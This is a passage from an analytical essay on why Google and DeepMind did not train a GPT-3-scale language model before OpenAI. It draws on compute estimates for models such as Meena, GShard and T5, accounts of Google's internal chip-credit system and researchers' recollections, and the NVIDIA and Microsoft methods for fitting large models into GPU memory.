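Estimating Meena's compute from its training tokens gives a similar answer. The usual rule gives 1.6 × 10^23, which is too high because the earlier turns of a conversation pass through only a small part of Meena's network, and those could make up as much as half of the tokens. With half the tokens, the result is 0.8 × 10^23. Adiwardana and colleagues compare their models after 738,000 training steps, which at about one second a step would take less than nine days. But they report 30 days and 10 trillion tokens for the best model, and both figures imply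 a month of training. Two members of the Meena team, David So and Quoc Le, were also among the authors who calculated its compute. Meena therefore probably used about a third of GPT-3's compute.

The Meena team had also come close to OpenAI's reasoning about scale. They asked whether simply making one neural network bigger would let a chatbot hold a good conversation, or whether it needed other components. People judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation, and the team averaged the two percentages. Ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. The best plain version of Meena scored 72%, compared with 86% for people. The team suggested that further reductions in perplexity might close the gap, though they did not know whether the trend would continue. That same month, Kaplan and colleagues published equations for how to lower the loss.

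Those equations show that Meena's compute was poorly divided for that purpose. They predict that a model with 2.6 billion parameters, Meena's size, will have a loss on web text of at least 2.2 nats, however long it trains. The same compute, divided as recommended, should bring the loss down to about 1.86. Google trained Meena on conversations instead of web pages, so its actual loss would differ, but the disadvantage of stopping at this size should be similar.

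Memory may explain why the model was so small. Adiwardana and colleagues filled as much of each processor core's 16 gigabytes as they could with parameters, leaving room for only eight training examples. Each core apparently held a complete copy of the model, so 2.6 billion parameters was close to the maximum. The team could have split a larger model across cores, as Google had done with T5. But a small model is also cheaper to run, and Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by NVIDIA that running finished models makes up 80–90% of the work in machine learning. Training a small model for a long time could therefore be a sensible choice for a company planning to serve a chatbot to millions of people.

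### Why 600 billion parameters can be less than 11 billion

Google passed GPT-3's parameter count a month after the GPT-3 paper. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) described a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters that translates from 100 languages into English. They called scaling a "sure-fire approach" to better quality. Their model was much larger than any OpenAI had built, although it took less compute than T5.

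In every second layer, GShard sends each token to at most two of 2,048 experts. Patterson and colleagues calculate that a token uses 0.25% of the parameters, or about 1.5 billion. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters for each token, more than 100 times as many. Training GShard took four days on 1,024 TPUs and 1.33 × 10^22 operations, which is 4% of GPT-3's compute.

The parameters that a given token doesn't use still add capacity, because different tokens use different experts and the whole network can store more than a small dense one. GShard compared its models with a dense translation model of 2.3 billion parameters, which improved on separate models for each language by an average of 6.1 BLEU points. A mixture of experts with 12.5 billion parameters gained 5.9. For languages with little training data, a mixture needed 37 billion parameters to match the dense model. In this comparison,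 a sparse model needed roughly 5 to 16 times as many parameters for a similar result. These ratios apply to translation and to particular arrangements of experts, so we can't use them to calculate the size of an equivalent dense language model. But they show why comparing GShard's 600 billion parameters directly with GPT-3's 175 billion is misleading.

Sparse models appealed to Google partly because its dense ones were so expensive to train. The dense translation model took six weeks on the same number of chips, ten times as much chip time as GShard and even more than Meena. Much of this seems to have come from the software. Lepikhin and colleagues say the dense model processed about 4 million tokens in each of 300,000 steps, so by the usual rule it took

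6 × (2.3 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations.

This is only slightly more than GShard took. Google had split the dense model with a different system, GPipe, which gives successive layers to different processors and can leave some of them waiting for others. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the chips did about a tenth as much useful work per second as they did for Meena. Researchers who thought this inefficiency was normal for large dense models would have had a strong reason to prefer mixtures of experts, but T5 shows that it could be much smaller.

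### Google's compute beside GPT-3's

For each project, the table lists the largest model with enough published detail to compare. Some of the compute figures are estimates worked out above.

| Published | Google model | Purpose | Parameters | Operations | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2016 | Recurrent network | Predicting news text | 1.04 billion | 6 × 10^19 | 0.02% |
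| Jan 2017 | Mixture of experts | Predicting news text | 137 billion, sparse | 5 × 10^18 | 0.002% |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Translation | 213 million | 2 × 10^19 | 0.007% |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | Fine-tuning | 340 million | 5.3 × 10^20 | 0.2% |
| Nov 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow | Predicting news text | 4.9 billion | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.1% |
| Oct 2019 | T5 | Fine-tuning | 11 billion | 3.3–4.1 × 10^22 | 11–13% |
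| Jan 2020 | Meena | Conversation | 2.6 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 36% |
| June 2020 | GShard | Translation | 600 billion, sparse | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4% |

The parameter column goes up and down without much pattern, but the compute used for Google's largest run grew about 200-fold between BERT and Meena, in little more than a year. So Google was scaling very fast, but it was not putting the compute into a large general-purpose language model.

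GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters as Meena but took only 2.8 times as much compute. If Google had divided Meena's compute between model size and training text as OpenAI did for GPT-3, it could have trained a model with about 104 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. That model would have been 40 times as large as Meena, and GPT-3 was only 1.7 times as large as that. Most of the difference in size therefore came from how Google divided its compute, rather than how much it used.

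The 104-billion-parameter model would also have performed modestly worse than GPT-3, with a loss about 5% higher according to OpenAI's compute equation. With the same compute, Google could also have used the ratio that DeepMind later recommended, about 20 tokens per parameter, and trained a model of roughly 30 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens.

Training all of GPT-3 would not have required new hardware either, only more time on what Google had. OpenAI's run used 10,000 GPUs and lasted about 15 days, by Patterson and colleagues' figures. The chips that trained Meena would have needed

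(3.14 × 10^23) ÷ (4.33 × 10^16 operations a second) ≈ 7.3 million seconds ≈ 84 days

at the speed they reached for Meena. This is twice as long as Google had spent on the dense translation model, so two sets of these chips could have done it in the same six weeks. The electricity that GPT-3 used was about 0.01% of what Google consumed in 2019. Whether a research team could have obtained that many chips for a language model is a question about how Google allocated them.

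The engineering was less certain, since Google had never trained a dense model above 11 billion parameters. A model of GPT-3's size would have had to run well when split across many more chips. Meena's speed doesn't prove that it would, because each core held a full copy of Meena. Lepikhin and colleagues warned that the processor time needed for dense models tends to grow faster than their size, because processors spend more time communicating and waiting. They also tried a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, but left out its results because the calculations became numerically unstable.

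Still, Google had already solved much of the problem. T5 was too large for a single core, yet its chips ran at 37% of their maximum speed, compared with 20% for OpenAI's chips on GPT-3. The chips that held GShard's 600 billion parameters also had enough memory for GPT-3's 175 billion. Google would probably have had some failed and slow runs before it trained a dense model of this size, as any laboratory would. But it had the chips and most of the software by the end of 2019, so it lacked a model like GPT-3 mainly because of what it chose to train.

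## Why did Google or DeepMind not train a GPT-3 first?

Google had two large AI laboratories in 2019, and each had a different reason for not training a model like GPT-3 first. Some people at Google Brain, in California, wanted to train an enormous language model but did not control enough computing time. DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, could concentrate its computers on a favoured project, but its leaders preferred games and scientific problems and doubted that a machine could learn enough from text.

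Most people who have explained this did so after ChatGPT had made the missed opportunity famous. Some had left to found companies and others were still leading Google, so their motives, as well as their memories, may have shaped their accounts.

### A market in computing time

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3, then led Google's work on large language models for about a year. He told Latent Space that Google Brain allocated chips through a "Brain Credit Marketplace". Researchers received credits to spend on chips, at a rate that depended on supply and demand. To run a giant job, he said, a researcher had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

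Two other former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, describe the same system in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Goldie, who remembers it more fondly, says researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, and that this was a powerful way to "make something happen".

A market like this suits a laboratory with many small projects. Researchers with an urgent experiment can outbid those who can wait, and no manager has to decide whose idea is best. It works badly for one very large model, because each of the 20 colleagues has to give up experiments, and most of them gain little more than a place in a long list of authors if the model succeeds. A large purchase would also tend to raise the price of chips for everyone, including the buyer.

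Luan thinks Google needed somebody who could overrule the market. He compares a research leader to an investor managing a portfolio, who moves resources to the ideas that are working and closes down the rest, and says Google did not work this way while he was there. In his view, Google should have told Noam Shazeer, "Here's half of all of our TPUs," and would then have "destroyed" OpenAI.

Shazeer would have needed far less than half of Google's chips. Twice as many chips as Google used to train Meena, running at the same speed, could have trained GPT-3 in six weeks. Google would have had to make only a modest exception to its usual system, so Luan's counterfactual is more plausible than his wording suggests, and the system is a weaker excuse for not trying.

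The credit market did not prevent all large projects, since Google trained Meena and its dense translation model while it was in place. None of these witnesses explains how the two teams got so much computing time. They may have pooled credits, as Goldie describes, or a manager may have given them chips outside the market. In either case, somebody at Google was willing to give up a lot of other research for a chatbot and better translation. A general language model would have needed more support, but only about 2.8 times Meena's compute. The market made large projects depend on persuasion, so what Google's researchers and managers found persuasive still mattered.

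Luan's first-hand knowledge of the market came only from his time at Google. He inferred that it had held back Shazeer's team during GPT-3's development from what he found when he arrived. By the time of the interview he also had a start-up, Adept, to promote, and he argued that a new generation of companies would beat the existing laboratories just as OpenAI had beaten Google. Dai and Goldie had founded start-ups too, and both were explaining why they were better off outside Google. But they had no obvious reason to invent the credit system, and Goldie is a useful witness because she praised it.

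Google later showed that it could override such arrangements. Dai says that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief AI scientist, told Latent Space that he wrote a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". The memo probably dates from shortly before Google merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023, so it is better evidence about the years after GPT-3 than about 2019.

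Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has given a different reason for the merger, which is that even Google did not have enough compute for two "frontier projects" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). That shortage cannot explain why Google did not train a GPT-3 in 2019, when a single model of that size would have taken a tiny part of its electricity. Google's leaders only had to decide that the model was worth interrupting some small projects, and could have kept their other large ones going.

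### Did they lack the courage of their convictions?

Gwern argued in July 2020 that Google and DeepMind had no secret rival to GPT-3 because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Sutskever and Amodei did. In Gwern's view, Google Brain was too practical and short-term, and built models like GShard mainly because it expected to use them in Google Translate. DeepMind thought general intelligence would require reproducing the brain module by module, and that researchers still had to invent most of the modules. OpenAI could not win by DeepMind's method, so it bet on scaling, an unpopular idea, as a start-up would.

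Gwern also argued that OpenAI's competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions", not money. The necessary budgets were trivial compared with what Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already spent on Go, the video game StarCraft and self-driving cars. Gwern thought the competitors would not admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late.

This was an outsider's guess, and it began with "as far as I can tell". Gwern had also publicly defended the scaling hypothesis, and the failure of richer laboratories to act on it could suggest that its defenders had understood AI better. But Gwern wrote more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people thought Google had missed anything. Gwern noted that the GPT-3 paper had come out to "remarkably little interest from researchers". The argument therefore relies much less on hindsight than most later arguments do.

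A commenter in the same discussion replied that Google Brain had built T5, a much larger transformer, only about half a year after GPT-2 and had concluded that size was a key part of progress. The commenter would not be surprised if Google released a trillion-parameter model that year.

This was a very good forecast of parameter counts. GShard had already reached 600 billion parameters, and its builders had tried a trillion-parameter version that proved numerically unstable. In January 2021 Google published Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with about 1.6 trillion parameters, so the forecast was off by less than a month.

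But neither was the kind of model Gwern had said Google lacked. Switch Transformer, despite its size, does less computation per token than T5. GShard was built for translation, as Gwern had said. Zhifeng Chen, who worked on it with Lepikhin and colleagues, told a chip conference in August 2020 that the goal was a single translation model for all languages and domains. Google believed strongly enough in adding parameters to build two of the largest networks in the world, but it had not yet decided to devote the computation needed to train a dense model of GPT-3's size, or to test what such a model could do without fine-tuning.

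Gwern made one exception at Google Brain, saying that Quoc Le's group "occasionally surprises you". Le was on the Meena team. Google later published measurements of Meena's compute, which suggest that the exception was more important than Gwern realised. Part of Google Brain was already using compute on nearly the same scale as OpenAI, but to train a chatbot.

### Would waiting have been reasonable?

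Another participant asked whether Google might be right to hold back. Applying enormous amounts of computing to the algorithms of 1997 would have improved them, but the results might not have been worth the money. The participant thought there was perhaps a 30% or greater chance that scaling language models would be equally unprofitable over the next five years.

Gwern agreed that the chance was at least 30%, but replied that this still left a 70% chance of being first to market with a technology worth a trillion dollars. Taking those numbers literally, spending $1 billion would buy an expected

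0.7 × $1,000 billion = $700 billion.

Even a 1% chance would be worth $10 billion. On this reasoning, Google only had to take the scaling hypothesis seriously and did not need to be convinced by it.

The calculation assumes that a company must be first to collect the trillion dollars. Google had good reason to doubt that, because it owned the chips, employed many of the inventors and already had billions of users. If OpenAI's experiment failed, Google would have saved its money, and if it succeeded, Google could copy it with much less uncertainty. The calculation should therefore compare going first with following a year or two later, and the gain from going first may be a small part of the total.

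A company could reasonably wait on these grounds even if it believed that scaling would probably work. But none of the witnesses remembers Google making this calculation. Luan recalls people there "fighting valiantly" to scale up and failing to gather enough support, which sounds more like an unresolved dispute than a plan to let OpenAI take the risk.

About two years later, after Google had published its large language model PaLM, Gwern returned to the discussion and wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020" and had enthusiastic supporters of it. DeepMind had changed fairly quickly, judging by when it seemed to have started work on its model Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. Gwern still thought mixtures of experts had been a distraction, but by then management seemed to be the larger problem, because the laboratories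 struggled to turn research into products and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups.

Gwern added that this change was no great surprise, but the change is hard to reconcile with Gwern's 2020 prediction that the competitors were too "deeply philosophically wrong" to respond until it was too late. Both laboratories changed course within about two years, without replacing their staff or their founders' philosophy. They had lacked evidence that they found convincing, and GPT-3 supplied it. That failing is less dramatic than the one Gwern first described, but OpenAI still played an important role because it went ahead without that evidence.

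### When Google would not release Meena

Google was also afraid of what a chatbot might say in public. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* traces the chatbot Meena to a side project by Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer. His team wanted to let outsiders use Meena, at least in the limited way that OpenAI had first released GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, says Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

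Google had reasons to be cautious. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Google adopted AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military. It also had more to lose than OpenAI, since people relied on its search engine for accurate information and search advertising brought in most of its revenue.

A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews, that the company had kept it back for various reasons over the years, and that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day. This was true, though it was also convenient for Google to say just after ChatGPT had embarrassed it. Meena's builders had found that it scored well below people in conversation. The story of a brilliant product held back by timid executives also suited De Freitas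 and Shazeer, who left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company. They declined to be interviewed, and much of the account comes from unnamed colleagues.

Refusing to release a model is different from refusing to train one. Google rejected Meena's release but let the team continue. Shazeer joined, and the team renamed the project LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, evidently wanted the research, because when the two researchers were preparing to leave, he personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, though he would not promise a public release.

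Caution about releasing GPT-2 to the public did not stop OpenAI from scaling. It held back the full model for months because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text, and then it trained GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

The dates also count against caution as the main explanation. Google finished training Meena only in December 2019, five months before OpenAI published GPT-3, so refusing to release Meena could not have affected what Google had trained before then. The best-known disputes over Google's language models came later, including the departure of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in late 2020 and an engineer's claim in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient.

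Caution could still have had an indirect effect. If managers expected that they could never let the public talk to a language model, they would have valued it mainly as a component of something else, such as translation or the Google Assistant. Improving a component probably would not have justified the largest training run in the company's history. This would help to explain why Google funded GShard and not a model without a specific application. No document from 2019 that shows a manager reasoning this way has become public.

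### What Brin admitted

Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, has distinguished the company's underinvestment in transformers from its reluctance to release chatbots. At Stanford University in December 2025, he said that Google "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer paper. It "underinvested", did not take the work as seriously as it should have, and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He added that the company was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025).

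When Brin said Google had underinvested, he must have meant that it put too little of its computing capacity into transformers. He cannot have meant that it had too few computers, because he said in the same answer that Google had long built data centres and designed its own AI chips, on a scale that few other companies could match. This reading fits how Google used its chips in 2019.

Brin's admission of failure is more credible because, as a co-founder and board member, he had an interest in presenting Google well. But by then the admission risked little harm to Google. Lichtenberg reports that Alphabet's shares had risen by about 65% by the end of 2025 as its newest models succeeded, and a past mistake makes a recovery look more impressive. Brin also did not observe the work closely. He recalled telling Dean to do whatever he wanted with neural networks in their early years at Google,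 and he stepped back from daily work at the company in late 2019.

Brin had also not come to believe in scale above everything else. Later in the same conversation, he told a student that better algorithms had contributed more than added compute over the previous decade, and he called compute the dessert after the main course. He regretted that Google had neglected a promising technology, which is different from saying that its leaders should have accepted the scaling hypothesis in 2017.

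### What DeepMind considered worth solving

The credit market cannot explain DeepMind's choices, because DeepMind did not have one. It was more top-down than Google Brain, and its leaders gave the projects they chose plenty of resources. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on its Go program AlphaGo, told The Star that he had ample computing power for it. DeepMind had also spent heavily on StarCraft. It was willing to scale up a method as long as the method addressed a problem its leaders wanted to solve.

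DeepMind's founders doubted that language was the basis of intelligence, which made text prediction an unlikely project for them. Their original business plan included the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" in a list of AI research's "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Sebastian Mallaby quotes the plan in his 2026 book about the company, in a passage that UX Magazine published as *The Infinity Machine*. The plan dates from around DeepMind's founding in 2010, so it is much better evidence of what the founders thought than anything they have said since ChatGPT.

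Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for his doubts. The first was the grounding problem. A program that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but he did not think it would understand what happens to a dropped glass or how heavy an object feels. It would have to act in the world, or at least in a simulated one, to learn those things. DeepMind's work on games followed from this view.

His second reason was the range of possible human behaviour, which he would once have guessed amounted to something like 10^50 bits. If so, all the text on the internet would cover a negligible part of it, and training on more text would be almost pointless, so he expected a model trained on all that text to be "pathetic". He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10^13, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of what people do.

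These figures express surprise, and nobody could have measured them in 2019. But the underlying worry was reasonable. OpenAI's equations predicted how well a larger model would guess the next token, but not whether it would understand what happens when a glass falls. Someone who doubted that text contained the information needed for that understanding could accept all of OpenAI's curves and still decline to train GPT-3.

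Hassabis calls grounding "the first thing I misjudged". He now thinks that language models acquire some grounding from the people companies hire to test them. That may be true of ChatGPT, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so anything GPT-3 had learned about the physical world came from text that people had already written. Hassabis is candid about the mistake, but he also presents it as one that any careful scientist might have made.

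The same book also gives a less flattering account. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", according to a passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Mallaby writes that academics in AI tended to look down on engineering, while OpenAI revered it.

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written by a former DeepMind researcher, makes a similar point. DeepMind had organised itself around problems with a clear endpoint, such as beating a champion at Go or predicting the shape of a protein. GPT-3 did not solve a problem of this kind, and no benchmark captured what was strange about using it. DeepMind also judged itself by papers in elite journals and conferences, whose reviewers often reject large engineering projects for lack of novelty. These standards made DeepMind unlikely to put a large part of its resources into a network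 of familiar design.

People at OpenAI expected the same reaction. Luan remembers helping Radford finish the GPT-2 paper and noticing that its description of the model took about a paragraph. They thought senior researchers would hate it and ask why anyone had done the work. They published it anyway because they cared more about solving the problem than about novelty.

The fear proved exaggerated, at least for GPT-3, which won a best-paper award in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. But nobody could have counted on that in 2019. The former researcher has a professional interest in how to build scientific teams and admires former colleagues at DeepMind, and so may prefer to blame culture rather than bad judgement. The two are hard to separate here, because Hassabis thought that language was an inadequate route to intelligence and also led a laboratory whose prizes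 went to other kinds of work.

### One explanation or several?

The phrase "the courage of their convictions" fits Google Brain better than DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders acted on their belief in learning through action and in hard scientific problems, committing people and computers to both. Google Brain had plenty of conviction about large language models, but Shazeer needed the agreement of people who did not share it. He had wanted a trillion-parameter model since 2017, and in 2018 he showed slides calling for a supercomputer to train a language model of nearly GPT-3's size. After Meena, he wrote an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World", according to *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023).

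At both Google and DeepMind, the people who believed in scaling language models were not the ones who controlled compute. At OpenAI they were largely the same people. Sutskever and Brockman were founders, and Amodei could obtain a large part of the company's compute for GPT-3. OpenAI was also small enough that a project of this size would visibly take resources from the rest, so its leaders had to decide for or against it. At Google nobody had to make that decision, and a proposal could fail because too few colleagues gave up their compute credits.

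Events after May 2020 help rank the explanations. Google was still refusing to release its chatbots in 2022, and Brain and DeepMind remained separate laboratories until 2023, yet both had trained large dense language models by then. The clear change was in the evidence, since GPT-3 had shown what such a model could do. If the credit market or fear of bad publicity had been the decisive obstacle, a rival's paper should not have made so much difference.

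How each laboratory was organised probably affected how fast it responded. A top-down laboratory should change direction quickly once its leaders change their minds, while one that depends on agreement among many researchers should take longer. Gwern, an outsider, had the tentative impression that DeepMind moved faster than Google Brain, even though Brain had started with far more experience of language models. This is only one person's impression, but it is what we would expect from Luan's account.

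The separation grew worse as believers in scaling left Google. Brin noted that some of the people behind OpenAI's success were "our people like Ilya", meaning Sutskever, who had left Google in 2015. Rafal Jozefowicz followed him to OpenAI after building Google's record-setting language model of 2016. Each of them left a company with enormous computing power for one that was readier to act on their conviction, and fewer people remained at Google to persuade the rest.

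Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, before he left Google again, this time for OpenAI, in June 2026. By the time Google paid, ChatGPT had settled the argument that Shazeer could not win in 2018. The payment was more than 200 times the estimated cost of the chips for GPT-3's final training run.

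## Were the other large models built independently of OpenAI?

Few of the other large models were built independently of OpenAI. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, other groups that trained large language models were mostly responding to GPT-2, Google's BERT or both. After May 2020, the groups that trained dense models as large as GPT-3 were almost certainly responding to it. But some of the earlier groups had their own reasons for wanting a large model, and NVIDIA and Microsoft solved an engineering problem that anyone training one on GPUs would have faced.

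A group could use GPT-2's design, its method of collecting text or the tests OpenAI had chosen, and still have reasons for building a large model that didn't come from OpenAI. Those reasons matter most here, because a group that wanted a large model anyway could have found another design. Google, for example, had published a decoder-only transformer before GPT-1.

### Four models that followed GPT-2, BERT or Meena

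Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented Grover in May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version. They feared that people would use such models to write fake news, and built one to learn how to detect it. Grover used GPT-2's design, and its largest version had the same 1.5 billion parameters, but they trained it on news articles. Without GPT-2, they would probably have had no reason to build Grover, since it was meant to counter the threat from models like GPT-2.

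Salesforce's CTRL, from September 2019, had 1.6 billion parameters. Salesforce wanted more control over what a model writes, so it trained CTRL to respond to codes at the start of a prompt that specify a style or type of source. The training text included a recreation of the web pages OpenAI had collected for GPT-2. But in 2018, several of the same Salesforce researchers had already trained one network on ten language tasks by phrasing each as a question, and the GPT-2 paper cites that work. Salesforce might therefore have built something like CTRL anyway, though GPT-2 probably influenced its size.

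Facebook's RoBERTa (July 2019) was a response to BERT. Its builders suspected that Google had not trained BERT for long enough, and they got much better results from nearly the same design by training longer on about ten times as much text. RoBERTa had only 355 million parameters. Facebook borrowed GPT-2's way of dividing text into tokens and used a recreation of its web-page dataset, but it would have had a reason to do the project even if GPT-2 had not existed. BERT itself was not completely independent of OpenAI, because Google had made its smaller version the same size as GPT-1 to compare them.

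In April 2020, a month before the GPT-3 paper, Facebook released the chatbot Blender, whose largest version had 9.4 billion parameters. Facebook pre-trained it on Reddit conversations, fine-tuned it on dialogues that showed knowledge, empathy and personality, and compared it with Google's Meena. Blender is the best example of a large model from outside Google that owed little to OpenAI, but Facebook's goal was to build a better chatbot.

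### Getting past the memory limit

Anyone who wanted a much larger model than GPT-2 first had to fit it into memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, explain why this was difficult. GPT-2's parameters take up only 3 gigabytes, at two bytes each, yet a GPU with 32 gigabytes could not train it by the usual method. Training also requires a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how to adjust it. The standard training algorithm, Adam, keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages as well. For each parameter, that makes

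2 bytes (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 12 (precise copy and two averages) = 16 bytes.

GPT-2 therefore needs 24 gigabytes before the GPU stores any intermediate results. Processing 32 passages at a time adds 60 gigabytes of these results, or about 8 if the GPU recalculates most of them instead of storing them. By the same rule, a model of GPT-3's size needs 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 88 such GPUs.

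NVIDIA's solution was to split each layer of the network across several GPUs. A transformer layer multiplies its input X by a large grid of numbers A, applies a nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a second grid. NVIDIA cut the first grid into blocks of columns, A₁ and A₂, and gave each GPU one block. This works because

f(XA) = [f(XA₁), f(XA₂)],

so each GPU can apply f to its own part without waiting for the others. Each GPU then multiplies its part by the matching rows of the second grid, and only after that do the GPUs add their results together. If NVIDIA had cut the first grid by rows instead, the GPUs would have had to exchange results before applying f, because f(a + b) is not the same as f(a) + f(b).

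*Megatron-LM* reports that this required only a few changes to ordinary software. NVIDIA split each copy of the 8.3-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs. In a cluster of 512, each GPU ran on average at 76% of the speed NVIDIA measured on a single GPU. The paper credits similar ideas in Google's Mesh-TensorFlow, which came out ten months earlier.

The method needs very fast connections between GPUs, because they exchange results several times in every layer. It worked well inside a single server, but when Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to spread a model with 40 billion parameters over two servers, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their maximum speed.

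Their own method, ZeRO, avoids storing the same data on every GPU. Usually each GPU holds a complete copy of the model, so 64 GPUs hold 64 identical copies of everything Adam needs. ZeRO instead gives each GPU a share to store, and the GPUs send each other the missing pieces when needed. Dividing up the gradients and Adam's numbers reduces the memory each GPU needs to as little as an eighth, without adding any communication. Dividing up the parameters as well reduces it to a 64th on 64 GPUs, but increases communication by 50%.

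With full ZeRO, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs, but Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that training it could take more than a year. So they built a partial version for models of around 100 billion parameters, which they considered within reach of existing hardware. They first published the method in October 2019. In a later version of the paper, they reported running 170-billion-parameter models efficiently and promised to release the code by the end of May 2020.

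These were tests of speed, and Microsoft did not train the 170-billion-parameter model to completion. But they show how close it was to being able to. A model with 100 billion parameters ran at 15 × 10^15 operations a second on 400 GPUs. At that speed, GPT-3's training would have taken

(3.14 × 10^23) ÷ (1.5 × 10^16) ≈ 2.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 8 months,

or less than a month on 4,000 GPUs if each of them kept up the same speed. The real time might have been about a third longer, because the measured speed may include the recalculation that saves memory. By the time OpenAI published GPT-3, then, at least one other group had software that could handle a model of that size on ordinary GPUs, and Google had equivalent software for its own chips.

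### What NVIDIA and Microsoft wanted

*Megatron-LM* presents the project as a way to provide "the tools necessary to take another step forward" in the growth of language models. It mentions BERT and GPT-2 together as models approaching the limits of a processor's memory. NVIDIA also had a commercial motive, since it sold the GPUs used to train large models.

OpenAI clearly influenced the larger of NVIDIA's two models. It had GPT-2's design, and its 174 gigabytes of training text included the news articles collected for Grover and a recreation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. NVIDIA tested it on LAMBADA and WikiText-103, which OpenAI had used for GPT-2, and beat the previous records on both. Without GPT-2, NVIDIA would have had to choose another model to enlarge.

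NVIDIA's researchers found that BERT's original design performed worse as they made it larger. They solved the problem by moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a suitable range. Results then improved steadily up to 3.9 billion parameters. This was original work on scaling up a Google model, so NVIDIA's interest in size did not depend on OpenAI.

But to demonstrate its GPUs and software, NVIDIA only needed a model somewhat larger than its customers had tried. It trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model on about 157 billion tokens, which by the usual rule took

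6 × (8.3 × 10^9) × (1.57 × 10^11) ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 operations,

or 2.5% of GPT-3's compute. That was roughly a week's work for its 512 GPUs. A company selling chips would have had little reason to pay for a run 40 times as large when a week's run made the point.

Microsoft's motives were closer to OpenAI's. In announcing Turing-NLG, Microsoft said it was "following the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". It had found that larger models trained on more varied text adapted to new tasks with fewer labelled examples, and concluded that training one big model and sharing it across tasks would be more efficient than building a new one for each. Microsoft had at most 100,000 labelled examples for one question-answering task, but Turing-NLG needed only a few thousand to beat the older system. The company hoped to use the model in products such as Office to help people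 write and to summarise documents.

This motive did not require the scaling hypothesis, and it would have remained if OpenAI had shut down. Labelled data is expensive, and Microsoft had many products that could share the cost of one model. Yet the trend Microsoft was following included GPT-2, which it named alongside BERT in its announcement. Microsoft also copied Megatron-LM, down to the type of training data, so Turing-NLG used much of what NVIDIA had taken from OpenAI. Microsoft's own contribution was ZeRO, which allowed it to train with 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that NVIDIA's method alone would have needed.

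Prestige may have been another motive. Microsoft described Turing-NLG as the largest language model "ever published", according to BigDATAwire. Competition for that title could have kept parameter counts rising without OpenAI, but a company could win it with a slightly larger model. T5 was 1.3 times as large as Megatron-LM, and Turing-NLG was 1.5 times as large as T5.

Microsoft is also a poor example of an independent company, because it had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI seven months before it announced Turing-NLG. It had less reason to train its own equivalent of GPT-3 while it was paying for OpenAI's computers. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent some of that money on its own language group, although OpenAI's progress was part of the reason it spent the money at all.

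After GPT-3, Microsoft and NVIDIA combined their methods and in October 2021 announced a dense model with 530 billion parameters, 31 times the size of Turing-NLG. GPT-3 probably encouraged them to build a model that large, but there were other possible causes. The largest model from either company had already doubled in size in the five months between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, and NVIDIA had since released a much faster GPU.

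### When did DeepMind start work on Gopher?

DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, a year before announcing it in December 2021. By the time of the announcement, several other companies had announced models larger than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* dates Gopher to December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Almost half of Gopher's training text came from web pages that DeepMind collected in November 2020, so the final training run cannot have started before then.

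There is no public record of when the Gopher project began, but DeepMind had people working on language before GPT-3. In 2019 Jack Rae, later the first author of the Gopher paper, published work on language models that could remember long passages, though the models were small.

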